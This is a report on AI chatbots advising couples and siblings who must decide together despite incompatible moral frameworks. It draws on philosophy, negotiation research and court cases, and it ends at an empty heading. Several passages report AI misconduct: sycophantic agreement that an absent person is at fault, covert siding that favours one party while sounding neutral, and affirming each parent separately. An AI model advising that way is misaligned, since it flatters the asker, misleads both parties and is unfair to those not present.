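# AI advice for people who must decide together but hold incompatible moral frameworks

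## Two people, two moral frameworks, one decision

Couples, co-parents and adult siblings sometimes have to make a decision together even though they disagree about what is morally right. People have long taken such disputes to relatives, clergy, counsellors and mediators, and many now also take them to AI chatbots. A chatbot's reply can easily favour one person's morality while sounding fair to both, a fault called covert siding in this report. AI developers have only recently begun to study how to avoid it, but philosophers, family mediators and scholars of public deliberation worked on parts of the problem long before chatbots existed.

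### A school and a hospital

Ruth and Daniel must choose one school for their daughter, who starts in the autumn. Ruth wants her congregation's school, and Daniel wants the secular public school nearby. Ruth holds that raising her daughter in the faith is a duty to God, which a parent may not drop just because the other parent objects. Daniel holds that the girl's future freedom to choose her own beliefs comes first, and that parents should not settle them for her while she is too young to choose.

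The hospital has asked Ana and her brother, Mark, to decide together whether to withdraw the feeding tube that keeps their mother alive. A severe stroke has left her unable to speak or swallow and awake only some of the time. Her doctors do not expect her to recover, and she left no instructions. Ana holds life sacred and thinks nobody may end it by taking away food. Mark thinks relieving suffering matters most and that it is wrong to keep their mother in this state. The tube stays in while they argue, so delay gives Ana the outcome she wants.

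Both families are invented. Ruth and Daniel can move their daughter after a year, whereas nobody can reverse a death, and this difference matters a good deal for advice.

Each pair faces a *shared decision*, meaning one choice that binds two or more people, none of whom can properly make it alone. Ruth could enrol the girl without telling Daniel, but he could fairly complain that half of that decision was his. Who has the legal power to decide is a separate question. The answer varies by country, and a person who can legally decide alone may still owe someone else a say.

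A *moral framework* is the values a person reasons from, together with what that person thinks gives those values authority. The part about authority is easy to overlook because Daniel and Ruth might list similar values. Daniel may love the hymns, the festivals and the neighbours who bring soup, but he doesn't accept that God's command decides where his daughter goes to school. Ruth may care a great deal about the girl's freedom but deny that freedom could cancel a duty.

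### Facts, weights and foundations

People who quarrel over a moral question may agree about morality and disagree only about facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that moral disputes often rest on non-moral facts, as when two people differ over the death penalty because they hold different beliefs about its effects. Ruth and Daniel could be in that position. Perhaps Daniel believes that the congregation's school teaches little science and that its pupils hardly ever leave the faith, and Ruth believes he is wrong on both counts. They can check by visiting the school, reading the syllabus and talking to former pupils. If Daniel drops his objection after learning that many pupils later leave the faith on good terms with their families, the quarrel was about facts.

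Suppose instead that they agree on all of that. Both want the girl to belong somewhere and to meet people unlike herself. They agree that the congregation's school is better for belonging and the public school for variety, but Ruth cares more about belonging and Daniel more about variety. This is a disagreement about how to weigh shared values, and an arrangement that serves both values can reduce it. Sending her to the congregation's school and to a sports club with children from different backgrounds might satisfy both parents, because each values both belonging and variety.

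The sports club does not help resolve the original dispute. Ruth believes her duty limits what parents may weigh at all, rather than being one heavy consideration among others. Daniel denies that parents have the authority she claims. They disagree about moral foundations, so either of them could concede every fact about the school without changing their position.

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005), the philosopher Robert Fogelin contrasted deep disagreements with ordinary ones, such as a dispute over the order of a shopping trip. One person plans to pick up the fish last, and the other objects that the ice cream will melt. The objection works because both want their ice cream frozen and share countless other unstated beliefs. A deep disagreement comes from a clash of "framework propositions", the background commitments that determine what a person counts as a reason. It persists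 even after both sides have answered charges of bias, vagueness and question-begging, and facts don't resolve it. Fogelin's example was abortion: two people can agree on when the heartbeat begins, and even on the sanctity of human life, and still disagree about the moral status of the fetus. He didn't consider a disagreement deep just because it was intense or never resolved, since one side may just be stubborn.

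Fogelin concluded that no rational procedure can resolve a deep disagreement. *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* (Henderson, 2020) distinguishes two readings of why he thought so. On one, framework principles by their nature make rational argument impossible. On the other, argument can become impossible because the people involved lack common ground. The second reading leaves more hope for Ruth and Daniel, who have a household and a child together and so presumably share a lot of ground. Fogelin gave some support to this hopeful view. He thought that people take part in many overlapping ways of life, so someone whose religious views strike you as perfectly mad may still be an expert on short-term leases, and he warned against assuming that deep disagreements are common.

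These kinds of disagreement are hard to tell apart in practice. Philosophers call a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist even if both parties were as well informed, unbiased and reflective as human beings can be. An adviser can approximate this test by asking what each parent would choose if the other were right about the facts. But self-interest, prejudice or a failure of imagination can make a shallow dispute look radical, and philosophers have not agreed on a full list of such distortions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, for this reason, confident estimates of how much moral disagreement is radical may be premature. Similarly, a chatbot that tells Ruth and Daniel after ten minutes that their disagreement is foundational is guessing. A radical disagreement also need not be foundational, since two fully informed parents might always weigh belonging and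 variety differently. Most real quarrels probably combine these kinds of disagreement.

### Incompatible and incommensurable

Two moral frameworks are incompatible when nobody could fully accept both. Ruth's and Daniel's are incompatible because she believes a religious duty overrides all other considerations and he believes it doesn't.

Ruth and Daniel can still agree on a doctor, a bedtime and most of what they teach their daughter about lying. They might even pick the same school for different reasons. Neither has to be irrational or acting in bad faith, and one of them may be right. Moral realists, who think there are moral truths independent of human opinion, hold that two contradictory moral beliefs cannot both be true. Non-cognitivists think moral convictions are attitudes, closer to desires than to beliefs, and would say that Ruth and Daniel have desires that cannot both be satisfied.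 On either account, the couple must choose one school for their daughter, and an adviser can help them without first settling the nature of morality.

Incommensurability is a different idea, and philosophers use the word in several senses. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends the literal one: two values are incommensurable when no common unit measures both, as degrees measure temperature. Nobody can say that keeping a religious duty is worth three and a half times as much as an open future. People can still rank things without a unit, as Ruth does when she puts duty first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the word more strictly, for two options that are not equally good even though neither is better. The usual argument that such pairs exist can be illustrated with a family friend who feels the pull of both schools and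 finds neither the congregation's school (A) nor the public school (B) better. Now the congregation's school adds a free bus, which makes it slightly better (A+). If A and B had been equally good, A+ would have to be better than B. But the friend still doesn't find it better, so A and B were not equally good, although neither was better.

Some philosophers reply that the friend merely lacks knowledge, or that "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. Chang has argued elsewhere for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". The dispute affects what counts as a justified choice. If a justified choice must be at least as good as every alternative, the friend cannot make one if the schools are truly incommensurable. If it must only be no worse than any alternative, either school will do. This difficulty is more the friend's than the parents'. Ruth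 and Daniel are stuck because each has a ranking and the rankings differ. Learning that their values are incommensurable would not tell them whether there is a school both could accept.

### Three settings for AI help

In the simplest case, one person asks alone. Ruth types out the quarrel, and everything the chatbot has about Daniel comes from her. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's chatbot, sometimes agreed outright that the absent person was in the wrong, with only the user's account to go on. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user beyond what the evidence supports, is worst when the other person is not there to object. One parent may also do most of the asking. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which drew on a year of ChatGPT conversations from a panel of Americans, found that mothers asked about a child's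 health 2.6 times as often as fathers. If questions about schools follow the same pattern, which they may not, many family disputes reach chatbots mainly in the mother's words.

Ana and Mark can instead share a conversation, at one screen or in one thread, where both read every reply and can correct the other's version on the spot. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a New York Times article about a couple in their forties who use ChatGPT as a mediator in heated arguments because it slows the conversation down. But an ordinary chat window treats everything typed into it as one user's words unless the two people label their messages, and whoever types faster supplies more of the material. Mark will also withhold some things when Ana is beside him.

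The last option is for the AI to speak to each sibling privately and then to both together. Family mediators call the private conversation a caucus. Mark might admit there that he has barely slept for a month and partly wants it all to be over. Ana might say that she is less certain than she sounds. Such admissions can help the negotiation, but they also leave the AI with confidences to keep, so the siblings need to know before they start what it may repeat to the other.

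The way developers train language models makes the choice of setting more important than it may seem. A model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, and developers then tune it on judgements of its answers. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to give answers numerical scores that predict those picks. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, and it tends to write what raters liked. The raters usually see only the one conversation, so nobody asks Daniel whether the reply to Ruth was fair to him. When raters reason from different moral frameworks, the reward model blends their verdicts into a single score.

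Other models now grade some AI advice. To improve relationship advice, Anthropic had Claude write two responses to each of many synthetic scenarios. A separate instance of Claude then graded how well the responses followed the company's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. A developer using this method can include fairness to absent people in the grading standard, but someone still has to decide what fairness requires.

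### How many people ask

Anthropic took a random sample of 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier found about 38,000 conversations, or 6%, in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives. Relationships accounted for 12% of these, or about 0.7% of the filtered sample. That figure is a poor proxy for shared decisions because it includes questions such as how to talk to a crush and misses shared decisions filed under other topics. The researchers filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, and parenting, health, ethics and spirituality had their own categories. Ruth's question could have been filed under any of several categories, and Ana's quite possibly under health.

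The press reported a much larger figure at the end of November 2026. One version, in Sky TG24's Italian report *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026), is that 15% of ChatGPT conversations concern life advice and nearly half of those are about relationships between people. Faisal traces the number to Kashmir Hill's New York Times article of 29 November, "A.I. Is His Wingman", which drew on an internal document that an employee of OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, had shared with the newspaper. OpenAI has not published the figure. If it is accurate, around 7% of ChatGPT conversations ask for advice about relationships, some ten times Anthropic's share. Much of that gap may come from different definitions. Anthropic excluded requests for general information and opinion, and Faisal does not say what OpenAI's staff counted as life advice.

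Differing definitions also make it hard to compare figures over time. In September 2025, OpenAI's usage study classed 1.9% of conversations as advice on relationships and feelings or personal reflection, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. That share may have risen to 7% in little more than a year, but a broader category would produce the same increase. OpenAI's public data for September 2026 do little to resolve this. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that "practical guidance" made up 28.1% of consumer requests, but that category covers tutoring, how-to questions and fitness, and OpenAI bases the figure on single messages instead of whole conversations.

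Better evidence of growth comes from *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which used the same measure throughout. It examined 68,000 prompts from two public collections and found that people increasingly used language models as all-knowing authorities on subjective personal questions between 2023 and 2026. It also analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 participants donated from their chat histories. The participants were often unaware that they had been using a chatbot in this way, and expressed dissatisfaction when shown the analysis. The group is small, but if it is at all typical, Ruth could spend a month asking a chatbot which school to choose and then sincerely tell Daniel that she had only been thinking aloud.

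## How disputes over values differ from disputes over interests

Ruth and Daniel also quarrel over who gets Friday evenings free and who gets the car at weekends. These are *conflicts of interest*, meaning here disputes over who gets how much of something both parties want. The phrase more often describes an official with a private stake in a decision, and psychologists usually call quarrels like these "resource conflicts". In a *value conflict*, the parties differ over what is right or what matters. Leiden University's *De-escalation of value conflict* gives justice and religion as typical subjects of value conflicts, and time and money as typical subjects of resource conflicts.

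Disputes over interests often have a better solution than an even split. Suppose Ruth and Daniel each divide ten points between having evenings free and having the car. Daniel gives the evenings 8 and the car 2, and Ruth gives the evenings 3 and the car 7. If they split both evenly, each gets 5 points. If Daniel takes all the evenings and Ruth takes the car, he gets 8 and she gets 7. The sum of their scores, which researchers call the joint outcome, rises from 10 to 15. *Resolving Conflicts Between People and Over Time in the Transformation Toward Sustainability* calls this kind of swap an integrative agreement and explains that it depends on the parties having different priorities. If Ruth had scored the two things exactly as Daniel did, he would have lost a point for every point she gained, and they could have done no better than a compromise.

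A swap also requires both people to see the things as exchangeable, and Ruth would not score her duty to God alongside the car.

### One quarrel, two framings

Real disputes often involve both interests and values. In *Between a rock and a hard place*, a dissertation on mediating value conflicts, Illes (2021) uses a scale from earlier researchers that runs from pure conflicts over resources to pure conflicts over values, with mixed disputes in between. The school quarrel could fall almost anywhere on this scale. The congregation's school might charge fees and be half an hour away, with Daniel doing the driving. A neighbour who heard only about the driving would think the quarrel was over interests.

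People can hold the same position because of their values or their interests, so experimenters can keep the topic fixed and change only the reasons. In *Coping with conflict*, Harinck and colleagues (2018) asked male students to take a side for or against subletting an apartment. Some had to choose on moral grounds (whether they thought subletting was fair) and the others on financial grounds (whether it paid). Each man then learned that his partner disagreed, wrote down at least five arguments and presented them by webcam. The partner was a recording, so everyone who took the same side on the same grounds heard the same opposing speech.

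Kouzakova, Ellemers, Harinck and Scheepers had used this method in 2012. According to Illes, people who saw a disagreement as being about values felt more personally involved, and saw less common ground with the other side, than people who saw it as being about resources. Illes suggests that people expect others to share their values and turn inward when they find that others don't. In a follow-up, *At the Heart of a Conflict* (2014), Kouzakova's group measured participants' heart and circulatory responses. Value conflicts produced the pattern that psychologists associate with threat, while resource conflicts produced the pattern they associate with a challenge a person feels able to meet.

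The subletting experiment offers weaker support for the same conclusion. Testosterone rose in the men who argued about money but not in those who argued about fairness, which Harinck and colleagues took to mean that people feel better able to cope with disputes over resources. However, only 35 men supplied usable hormone data. All these experiments also show what happens when people *think of* a dispute as moral, which is not quite Ruth and Daniel's situation, since a student who calls subletting unfair for an afternoon may not care much about it.

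### Bargaining over values

Harinck and De Dreu (2004), in *Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements*, had people negotiate about either interests or values, under high or low time pressure. Those who negotiated about interests reached higher joint outcomes, especially when they had plenty of time, because they responded differently to deadlock. Negotiators with more time got stuck early more often, but those discussing interests then started looking for deals that served both sides, while those discussing values did not. If the same holds at home, advice to take more time may help Ruth and Daniel more with the car than with the school.

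In *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, Harinck and Druckman (2017) had 127 pairs negotiate over either resources or values and tested three possible remedies. Without help, the pairs with a value conflict generally did worse. When negotiators first thought positively about the other party, the pairs with a value conflict did better than those with a resource conflict. Neither stressing a shared identity nor having people consider the transaction costs helped in this way. A chatbot that keeps reminding Ruth and Daniel that they are both the girl's parents may therefore do less good than one that asks each what they admire in the other. The mediator's manner also seems to matter, since Harinck and Druckman got the best joint outcomes in a later experiment, *Values and interests*, by combining an implicit form of this positive thinking about the other party with a directive mediator.

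In one experiment, people negotiating over values proposed more compromises than people negotiating over interests, although some scholars think disputes over values cannot be bargained over at all. De Dreu told the podcast Social Science Bites (2023) that when groups fight over ideas "there is no middle ground, no trade-off". In the experiment, reported in *Activating an integrative mindset improves the subjective outcomes of value-driven conflicts*, Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel (2022) had 253 people play the manager of a travel company that must agree with another company on four hotel sites out of twelve. Some had a company code of values that favoured sustainable travel, while others had market research that favoured nightlife. Four of the sites suited the participant, four suited the other company, and four were compromises that neither side preferred. Participants could propose eight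 sites over two rounds, and the value-driven managers included an average of 2.7 compromise sites, against 1.7 for the rest. The groups did not differ significantly in how far their offers created gains for both sides.

The value-driven managers also liked the result less. Among the 191 participants who got the best deal available, they rated the negotiation 4.8 on a seven-point scale, while the others rated it 5.5. Reading a short text about being collaborative, curious and creative narrowed the gap to 5.2 against 5.3, but did not lead the value-driven managers to propose more trades. Participants were assigned their values and negotiated with a simulated company, so a parent in a real dispute would probably feel more strongly than they did. Even so, the ratings are a reason not to judge advice only by whether the parties sign an agreement, because Ana could agree to a plan for her mother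 and still feel that she had sold out.

Druckman, Broome and Korper (1988) compared three ways of negotiating when interests and values are linked. Some negotiators discussed their values before bargaining, others set their values aside and bargained only over interests, and the rest bargained over interests still tied to values nobody had examined. The first two groups each reached more resolutions than the third.

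Ruth and Daniel could spend an evening discussing what a parent owes a child, without having to decide anything, and leave fees and driving for another day. Or they could first work out who would pay and drive under each choice of school. Setting values aside has a limit, since they will still have to choose the school after they settle the driving. Ruth may also hear a suggestion to stick to practicalities as a request to drop her reasons and argue on Daniel's terms.

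Mediators of real disputes also succeed less often when the dispute is over values. Illes cites a study of international mediation by Bercovitch and Houston (1996), which found success rates of 70% in resource conflicts, 66.7% in ethnic disputes and 50.4% in ideological disputes. The disputes were not randomly assigned to mediators, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Still, a success rate of about half is evidence against the idea that ideological disputes have no middle ground.

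### Protected values and taboo trade-offs

A *protected value*, also called a sacred value, is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other ordinary goods. People can care a great deal about something without treating it as a protected value. Mark, for example, may badly want to keep the house he grew up in but still be willing to sell it for enough money.

Tetlock and colleagues (2000) studied how people judge someone who merely considers exchanging a protected value for an ordinary good, which they called a *taboo trade-off*. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can spend a large sum to save a sick boy or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. People thought worse of the administrator if he deliberated for a long time, even when he saved the boy. Long deliberation made him look better when he had to choose between two sick boys, which Tetlock's group called a *tragic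 trade-off* because it sets one protected value against another. In a taboo trade-off, then, people object partly to the weighing itself. If a chatbot asks Ana what another year of care would cost, she may feel that it is already putting a price on her mother.

Critics could fairly object that this line of research relied mostly on North American students and imaginary cases. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) contrasts such samples with surveys of people who live with the conflict in question. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments run inside surveys of that kind, with 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Every participant opposed the compromises on offer, and some also said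 that no benefit to their people could justify one. These "moral absolutists" made up 46% of the settlers on the question of giving up land, 54% of the students on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and about four in five refugees on the right of return.

Each participant read one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment with settlers, the basic version created two states, with Israel giving up 99% of the West Bank and taking in no refugees. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. The third left out the money and had the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return. Since Israel would take in no refugees under any version, giving up the claim would change nothing in practice, but the Palestinians would be renouncing something sacred to them.

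The money made participants who were not absolutists oppose the deal less, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent resistance. Some of the experiments offered a life free of war and terrorism instead of cash, and that backfired as well. The symbolic concession, by contrast, cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers to a quarter and roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students. It did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would succeed, so they were apparently responding to the gesture itself. Atran, writing for the Library of Social Science (2018), says that later work by his group, which also covers Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, has found that material incentives can backfire.

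### From a national conflict to a family

Much of this does not carry over to family disputes, and a family adviser can learn almost nothing from the size of the effects. The participants were judging hypothetical deals with an enemy after decades of bloodshed, and the measures included joy at a suicide attack. Ruth and Daniel love each other, or once did, and have a child to bring up. A settler could reject the deal in a survey without consequences, while Ruth has to go on living with Daniel after she refuses him.

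The direction of the effects is more likely to hold. Students with nothing at stake also recoil from putting a price on a protected value, and one mediator told Illes that asking people to give up part of a value backfires. The failure of the peace-and-prosperity offers is also relevant, because families rarely offer each other cash and more often offer peace at home. Daniel might tell Ruth that the arguments would stop if she gave way on the school, and she might take that as a bribe.

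The difference between absolutists and everyone else probably applies here too. More than half the settlers did not treat the land as a protected value, although many of them stood to lose their homes. A person's cause is therefore a poor guide to whether they would accept an exchange. An adviser who hears that Ruth is religious cannot conclude that she would refuse every deal, and Daniel may be unwilling to trade his daughter's freedom to choose her beliefs for anything.

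To make a symbolic concession, Daniel would have to give up something he values. He might tell Ruth that he recognises her duty is real. He should say this only if he believes it. He might also offer to take the girl to services himself, despite his conviction that parents should leave such things open. We can only guess whether such gestures work between spouses as they did between Israelis and Palestinians.

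### The case against offering trades

AI mediators often propose trades, so the argument that they should not do so in a value conflict needs setting out in full:

1. At least one party holds a protected value that the decision would breach.
2. That person will take an offer of ordinary goods in return as an affront, and will dig in.
3. A trade proposed by an adviser is an offer of that sort.
4. An adviser should not make proposals that predictably harden a dispute.
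5. Therefore an adviser should not propose trades in a value conflict.

The conclusion is too broad, because many value conflicts involve no protected value. If Ruth and Daniel merely weigh shared values differently, an arrangement like the sports club may suit them both. People may also be able to trade one moral concession for another, since absolutists in Ginges and colleagues' experiments were less hostile when the other side gave up something sacred too. Ruth and Daniel can still bargain over fees and driving, provided neither offers them in exchange for a concession on the school.

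A more awkward objection to the claim that people will dig in is that they have a motive to call something sacred even when they would in fact trade it. Doing so rules out bargaining over the issue and leaves the other person to make all the concessions. The evidence that people do this is indirect. Ginges and colleagues recount that participants in earlier laboratory studies modified supposedly absolute commitments fairly easily. Some researchers concluded that such values were only "pseudosacred" and that people compromise once the consequences of holding out are bad enough. But someone who gives way was not necessarily bluffing. Ana may sincerely believe that she would never agree to remove the tube, then find that she can when a doctor describes the coming months.

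The peace-deal experiments partly test whether people call land sacred only to raise its price. If they did, a higher offer should make them less opposed to a deal, but the absolutists became more opposed. Bluffing is therefore a poor explanation of their answers on average. However, the deals were hypothetical, and a negotiator may feign outrage at one offer to draw out a better one. The experiments don't measure how often people bluff at home.

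An adviser who accepts every claim that a value is non-negotiable rewards people for making such claims. Mark, who is willing to discuss degrees of suffering, would end up making all the concessions to Ana, who won't discuss degrees at all. Yet an adviser cannot safely test a claim by making an offer, because an offer angers people whose claims are genuine. It is safer to ask Ruth whether she would accept a secular school under any circumstances, for instance if other children at the congregation's school were bullying her daughter. If she says yes, she has described a limit to her duty without being offered anything in exchange. The adviser should ask Daniel the same kind of question about keeping his daughter's future open, because otherwise only the religious parent has to prove that her value is real.

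## What it means not to take sides

An adviser who asks Ruth and her husband Daniel the same question treats them alike, but the answers may help only one of them. Suppose Daniel says he would accept the congregation's school if the girl could leave at eleven, and Ruth says that nothing would change her mind. Daniel has made a concession in reply to a fair question. Whether the adviser took Ruth's side depends on what neutrality means. Political philosophers have argued about that for decades, mostly in relation to governments. Many liberals hold that a state should be neutral between its citizens' conceptions of the good, meaning their views about what makes a life worth living.

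An adviser has much less power than a state, since it can't tax or jail anyone. Patten (2012) argues in *Liberal Neutrality* that governments have a fairness-based reason to be neutral that does not apply to individuals in the same way. A friend of the couple may tell Ruth outright that she is wrong. An AI adviser that has offered to help both parents with a joint decision has less freedom than the friend. The same model also advises many other families, so any slant it has affects all of them.

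### Effects, aims and reasons

*Neutrality of effect* requires that neither framework gain from the advice. Hardly any advice can meet this standard. If an adviser suggests visiting both schools and Daniel comes home charmed by the congregation's, Ruth has gained from a suggestion that nobody would call biased. Patten makes the same objection to applying the standard to states. Dull and unpopular ways of life are less likely to survive where people have basic liberties than where they are locked into those ways of life, yet liberals don't think they owe those ways of life any compensation. The standard also needs a baseline. Advice to remove the feeding tube is a loss for Ana compared with her mother's present care, but not compared with what would have happened if the doctors had never inserted the tube. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral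 and Political Philosophy*, defenders of state neutrality usually mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside.

*Neutrality of aim* requires only that the adviser not try to make one framework win. *Neutrality of justification* requires that none of the adviser's reasons presuppose one of the frameworks. "The public school is ten minutes away" meets this second requirement. "She can always take up religion later" does not, because it supports the public school only for someone who already thinks the girl should make that choice herself. "She should know God while she is young" also fails, because it presupposes the religious framework.

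Advice can meet both requirements and still be one-sided. Patten imagines legislators who establish the majority's religion because they expect it to strengthen the state's authority, without any view on whether the religion is true. Neither their aim nor their reason favours a faith, but the law does. A family adviser could make the same mistake by recommending the congregation's school because Ruth would take defeat harder and the household needs peace. That reason doesn't depend on whether God commands anything, but Daniel would lose because he is the calmer of the two.

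Patten therefore proposes *neutrality of treatment*, under which a state must accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally. He compares it to a philanthropist who gives two worthy projects the same amount of money, instead of whatever amounts would make them equally successful. Similarly, a council that opens its field to any team sport gives softball players and cricketers the same rights, even if there are too few cricketers for a game. An adviser can give each parent equal attention by asking equally searching questions, checking their factual claims with equal care and putting equal effort into stating their cases. It can control all of this, whereas the outcome depends on Ruth and Daniel. Equal treatment combined with neutral reasons seems to me the most that anyone can fairly ask of an adviser, and even that is difficult.

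### Splitting the difference, silence and double agreement

Splitting the difference can favor one side, though people often take it for neutrality. The midpoint between two positions depends on where each party starts, so Ruth could move it in her favor by asking for a boarding school run by her congregation. Splitting also treats the dispute as one over amounts. That fits Daniel's view, since he might accept a little less freedom for his daughter, but not Ruth's, because she thinks she has either kept her duty or broken it.

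An adviser who stays silent helps whoever the status quo favours. In the hospital case, that is Ana. If the local authority automatically gives the girl a place at the public school, an adviser who says nothing before the deadline helps Daniel.

A chatbot can also side with each parent in turn, telling Ruth in her chat that a parent's duty comes first and telling Daniel in his that the girl's freedom does. This treats them equally, but each returns to the argument more certain than before. Setting out the best case for each side where both parents can read it is different, because neither comes away believing that the chatbot agrees with them.

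### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* sorts objections to state neutrality into claims that the ideal is incoherent, that it is unworkable and that it is unattractive, and reports that opponents mostly press the first two. Applied to advice, their case runs as follows:

1. Every procedure for giving advice embodies some values.
2. An adviser must use some procedure.
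3. A procedure that embodies values favours the party whose framework fits those values better.
4. Therefore every adviser favours someone.

People often leave step 3 unstated, though the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Thomas Nagel made an early version of this attack against John Rawls, who had tried to derive principles of justice from a fair starting point. Rawls imagined people choosing the principles without knowing their own place in society or their own convictions. According to Patten, Nagel objected that this set-up was not neutral, because it presupposed the individualistic view that the best anyone can wish for is to pursue their own path unimpeded. Ruth could make a similar complaint about a chatbot that begins by asking each parent "What matters most to you?", because the question frames what she believes is a command as a preference.

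Premise 1 is hard to deny. Even tossing a coin presupposes that both claims deserve an equal chance, and Ruth may think it wicked to gamble with a duty. Patten would not deny it either. He calls neutrality a "downstream" value, meaning that people adopt it for the sake of other values that are not neutral. The United States might stay neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden. That motive is partial to Sweden, but the United States would still be neutral between Denmark and Norway. So an adviser may still be even-handed when its reason for not taking sides is that it values the couple's right to decide for themselves.

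An adviser can avoid premise 2 by refusing to help, but refusal also has effects, as the feeding tube case shows. The adviser could instead let Ruth and Daniel choose how to proceed. They might agree to consult a teacher from each school, or to let each parent rule out one option. The adviser would still need a way to get them to agree on a procedure, so this reduces its influence but doesn't remove it.

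Premise 3 is the weakest, because a value that both parties hold favours neither of them. Ruth and Daniel both think that nobody should decide against a parent without hearing that parent out, so a procedure based on that belief is neutral between them. A grandfather who believes that fathers should decide would object, but the decision isn't his. The adviser's task is therefore far easier than that of a government, which has millions of people to satisfy. *Public justification*, a standard from political philosophy, is similar. *A political liberal interpretation of liberal neutrality* (2012) equates it with neutrality and explains it as coercing people only when they have sufficient reason of their own to comply, though their reasons may differ.

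The impossibility argument at most rules out perfect neutrality, but neutrality comes in degrees. A chatbot that opens with "Children do best when they choose for themselves" favours Daniel more than one that asks each parent what they fear would happen at the other school, even if both are slightly biased.

When one party objects to the procedure itself, no procedure is neutral between them on that point. Ruth might hold that people may not discuss God's command at all, or Daniel might insist that the girl have a vote. Patten holds that states owe no neutrality to people whose way of life denies others a fair chance to pursue theirs. That limit doesn't settle the school dispute, because Ruth isn't trying to stop Daniel living as he likes. They disagree about what to do with a third person, who is too young to have a settled view. An adviser can at least tell them which value its procedure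 rests on and which of them rejects that value.

### A court that had to choose

The English case *Re G (Education: Religious Upbringing)* (2012) shows how hard it is to stay neutral when someone must decide. The separated parents of five children, aged three to eleven, came from the Chareidi (ultra-Orthodox Jewish) community. The father wanted single-sex schools run on Chareidi principles. The mother had left that community but still considered herself Orthodox, and she wanted coeducational "Modern Orthodox" schools where most pupils had television at home.

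*Manifestation of belief and religious upbringing* (Cranmer, 2012) quotes Lord Justice Munby's judgment for the Court of Appeal. Munby wrote that religion is not the business of secular courts and that "It is not for a judge to weigh one religion against another." A judge could still decide what was best for the children, by the standards of reasonable parents in 2012. Munby thought such parents aimed to provide equality of opportunity, both between communities and between boys and girls, to encourage aspiration, and to bring a child to adulthood well equipped to decide what kind of life to lead. He concluded that judges should be cautious about any upbringing that might close off those later decisions.

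*In the name of God* (Eskerie, 2012) reports evidence that boys at the ultra-Orthodox schools rarely gained secular qualifications beyond GCSEs, the exams usually taken at sixteen in England, and that girls did so even more rarely. A more liberal upbringing would strain the children's ties with their grandparents, while a strict one would strain their ties with their mother. The court also heard that children could move from a liberal community to a strict one more easily than the other way round. A welfare report found losses either way but on balance favoured the mother's schools. The trial judge agreed, and the father appealed. The appeal judges were reviewing that decision rather than making it afresh, and they dismissed the appeal. According to a summary by the barristers' chambers 4PB, *Re G (Children) (2012)* (2012), they found that the trial judge was "not plainly wrong".

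Nothing suggests that Munby set out to weaken Chareidi life, so the judgment probably counts as neutral in aim. Its justification is much harder to call neutral. Eskerie agreed wholeheartedly with the result but argued that keeping a child's choices open is itself a liberal ideal. A devout parent who believes there is one true path has a duty to keep the child on it, and sees little good in an opportunity to leave. Eskerie even suspected that he agreed with the court because he shared the majority's way of life, and thought it reasonable to predict that the more liberal option would prevail in every other case. The evidence about moving between communities concerned a matter of fact, but an easy way out counts in a school's favour only for someone who wants the child to have one.

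Other lawyers admired the judgment. Herring (2012), in *Welfare warfare*, called it a "tour de force", and George (2012), in *Looking to the 22nd Century*, praised its breadth and its attention to a child's relationships. Their praise was mainly for its account of welfare, which could be excellent without being neutral. James Wilson, who commented on Eskerie's article, came closer to defending its neutrality. He pointed out that both schools were religious, that the court had not imposed a secular education on anyone, and that one parent had to lose. But he also thought that a mother who had abandoned religion altogether would probably have won, which weakens his defence. Eskerie gave a better defence, which was that the parents had asked the court to decide and it could not refuse. This justifies the court in choosing by some standard of welfare but doesn't make that standard neutral.

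*Re M (Children)* (2017) tested Eskerie's bet five years later. The trial judge refused direct contact between five ultra-Orthodox children and their transgender father because the community would shun the children if they saw him. The judge regretted this result but thought the children's welfare required it, so a test centred on welfare favoured the stricter side. But the Court of Appeal quoted Munby's three objectives, allowed the father's appeal and sent the case back for another hearing.

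American courts have often tried to avoid choosing between parents' religions. In *Zummo v. Zummo* (1990), a Jewish mother and a Catholic father had agreed before marrying to raise their children as Jews. After the divorce, a trial judge barred the father from taking them to services contrary to the Jewish faith. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania lifted the ban, holding that a court may restrict a parent's religious teaching only on evidence of a substantial threat of harm to the particular child. Each parent could share their own religion during their own time with the children.

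Patten calls this general strategy privatization. The state applies the same rules to everyone and otherwise leaves people's ways of life alone. It worked for the Zummos because a child can go to synagogue with one parent and Mass with the other. Ruth and Daniel could use this approach at weekends, but their daughter cannot attend two schools, so someone would still have to choose the school.

### Covert siding and how to detect it

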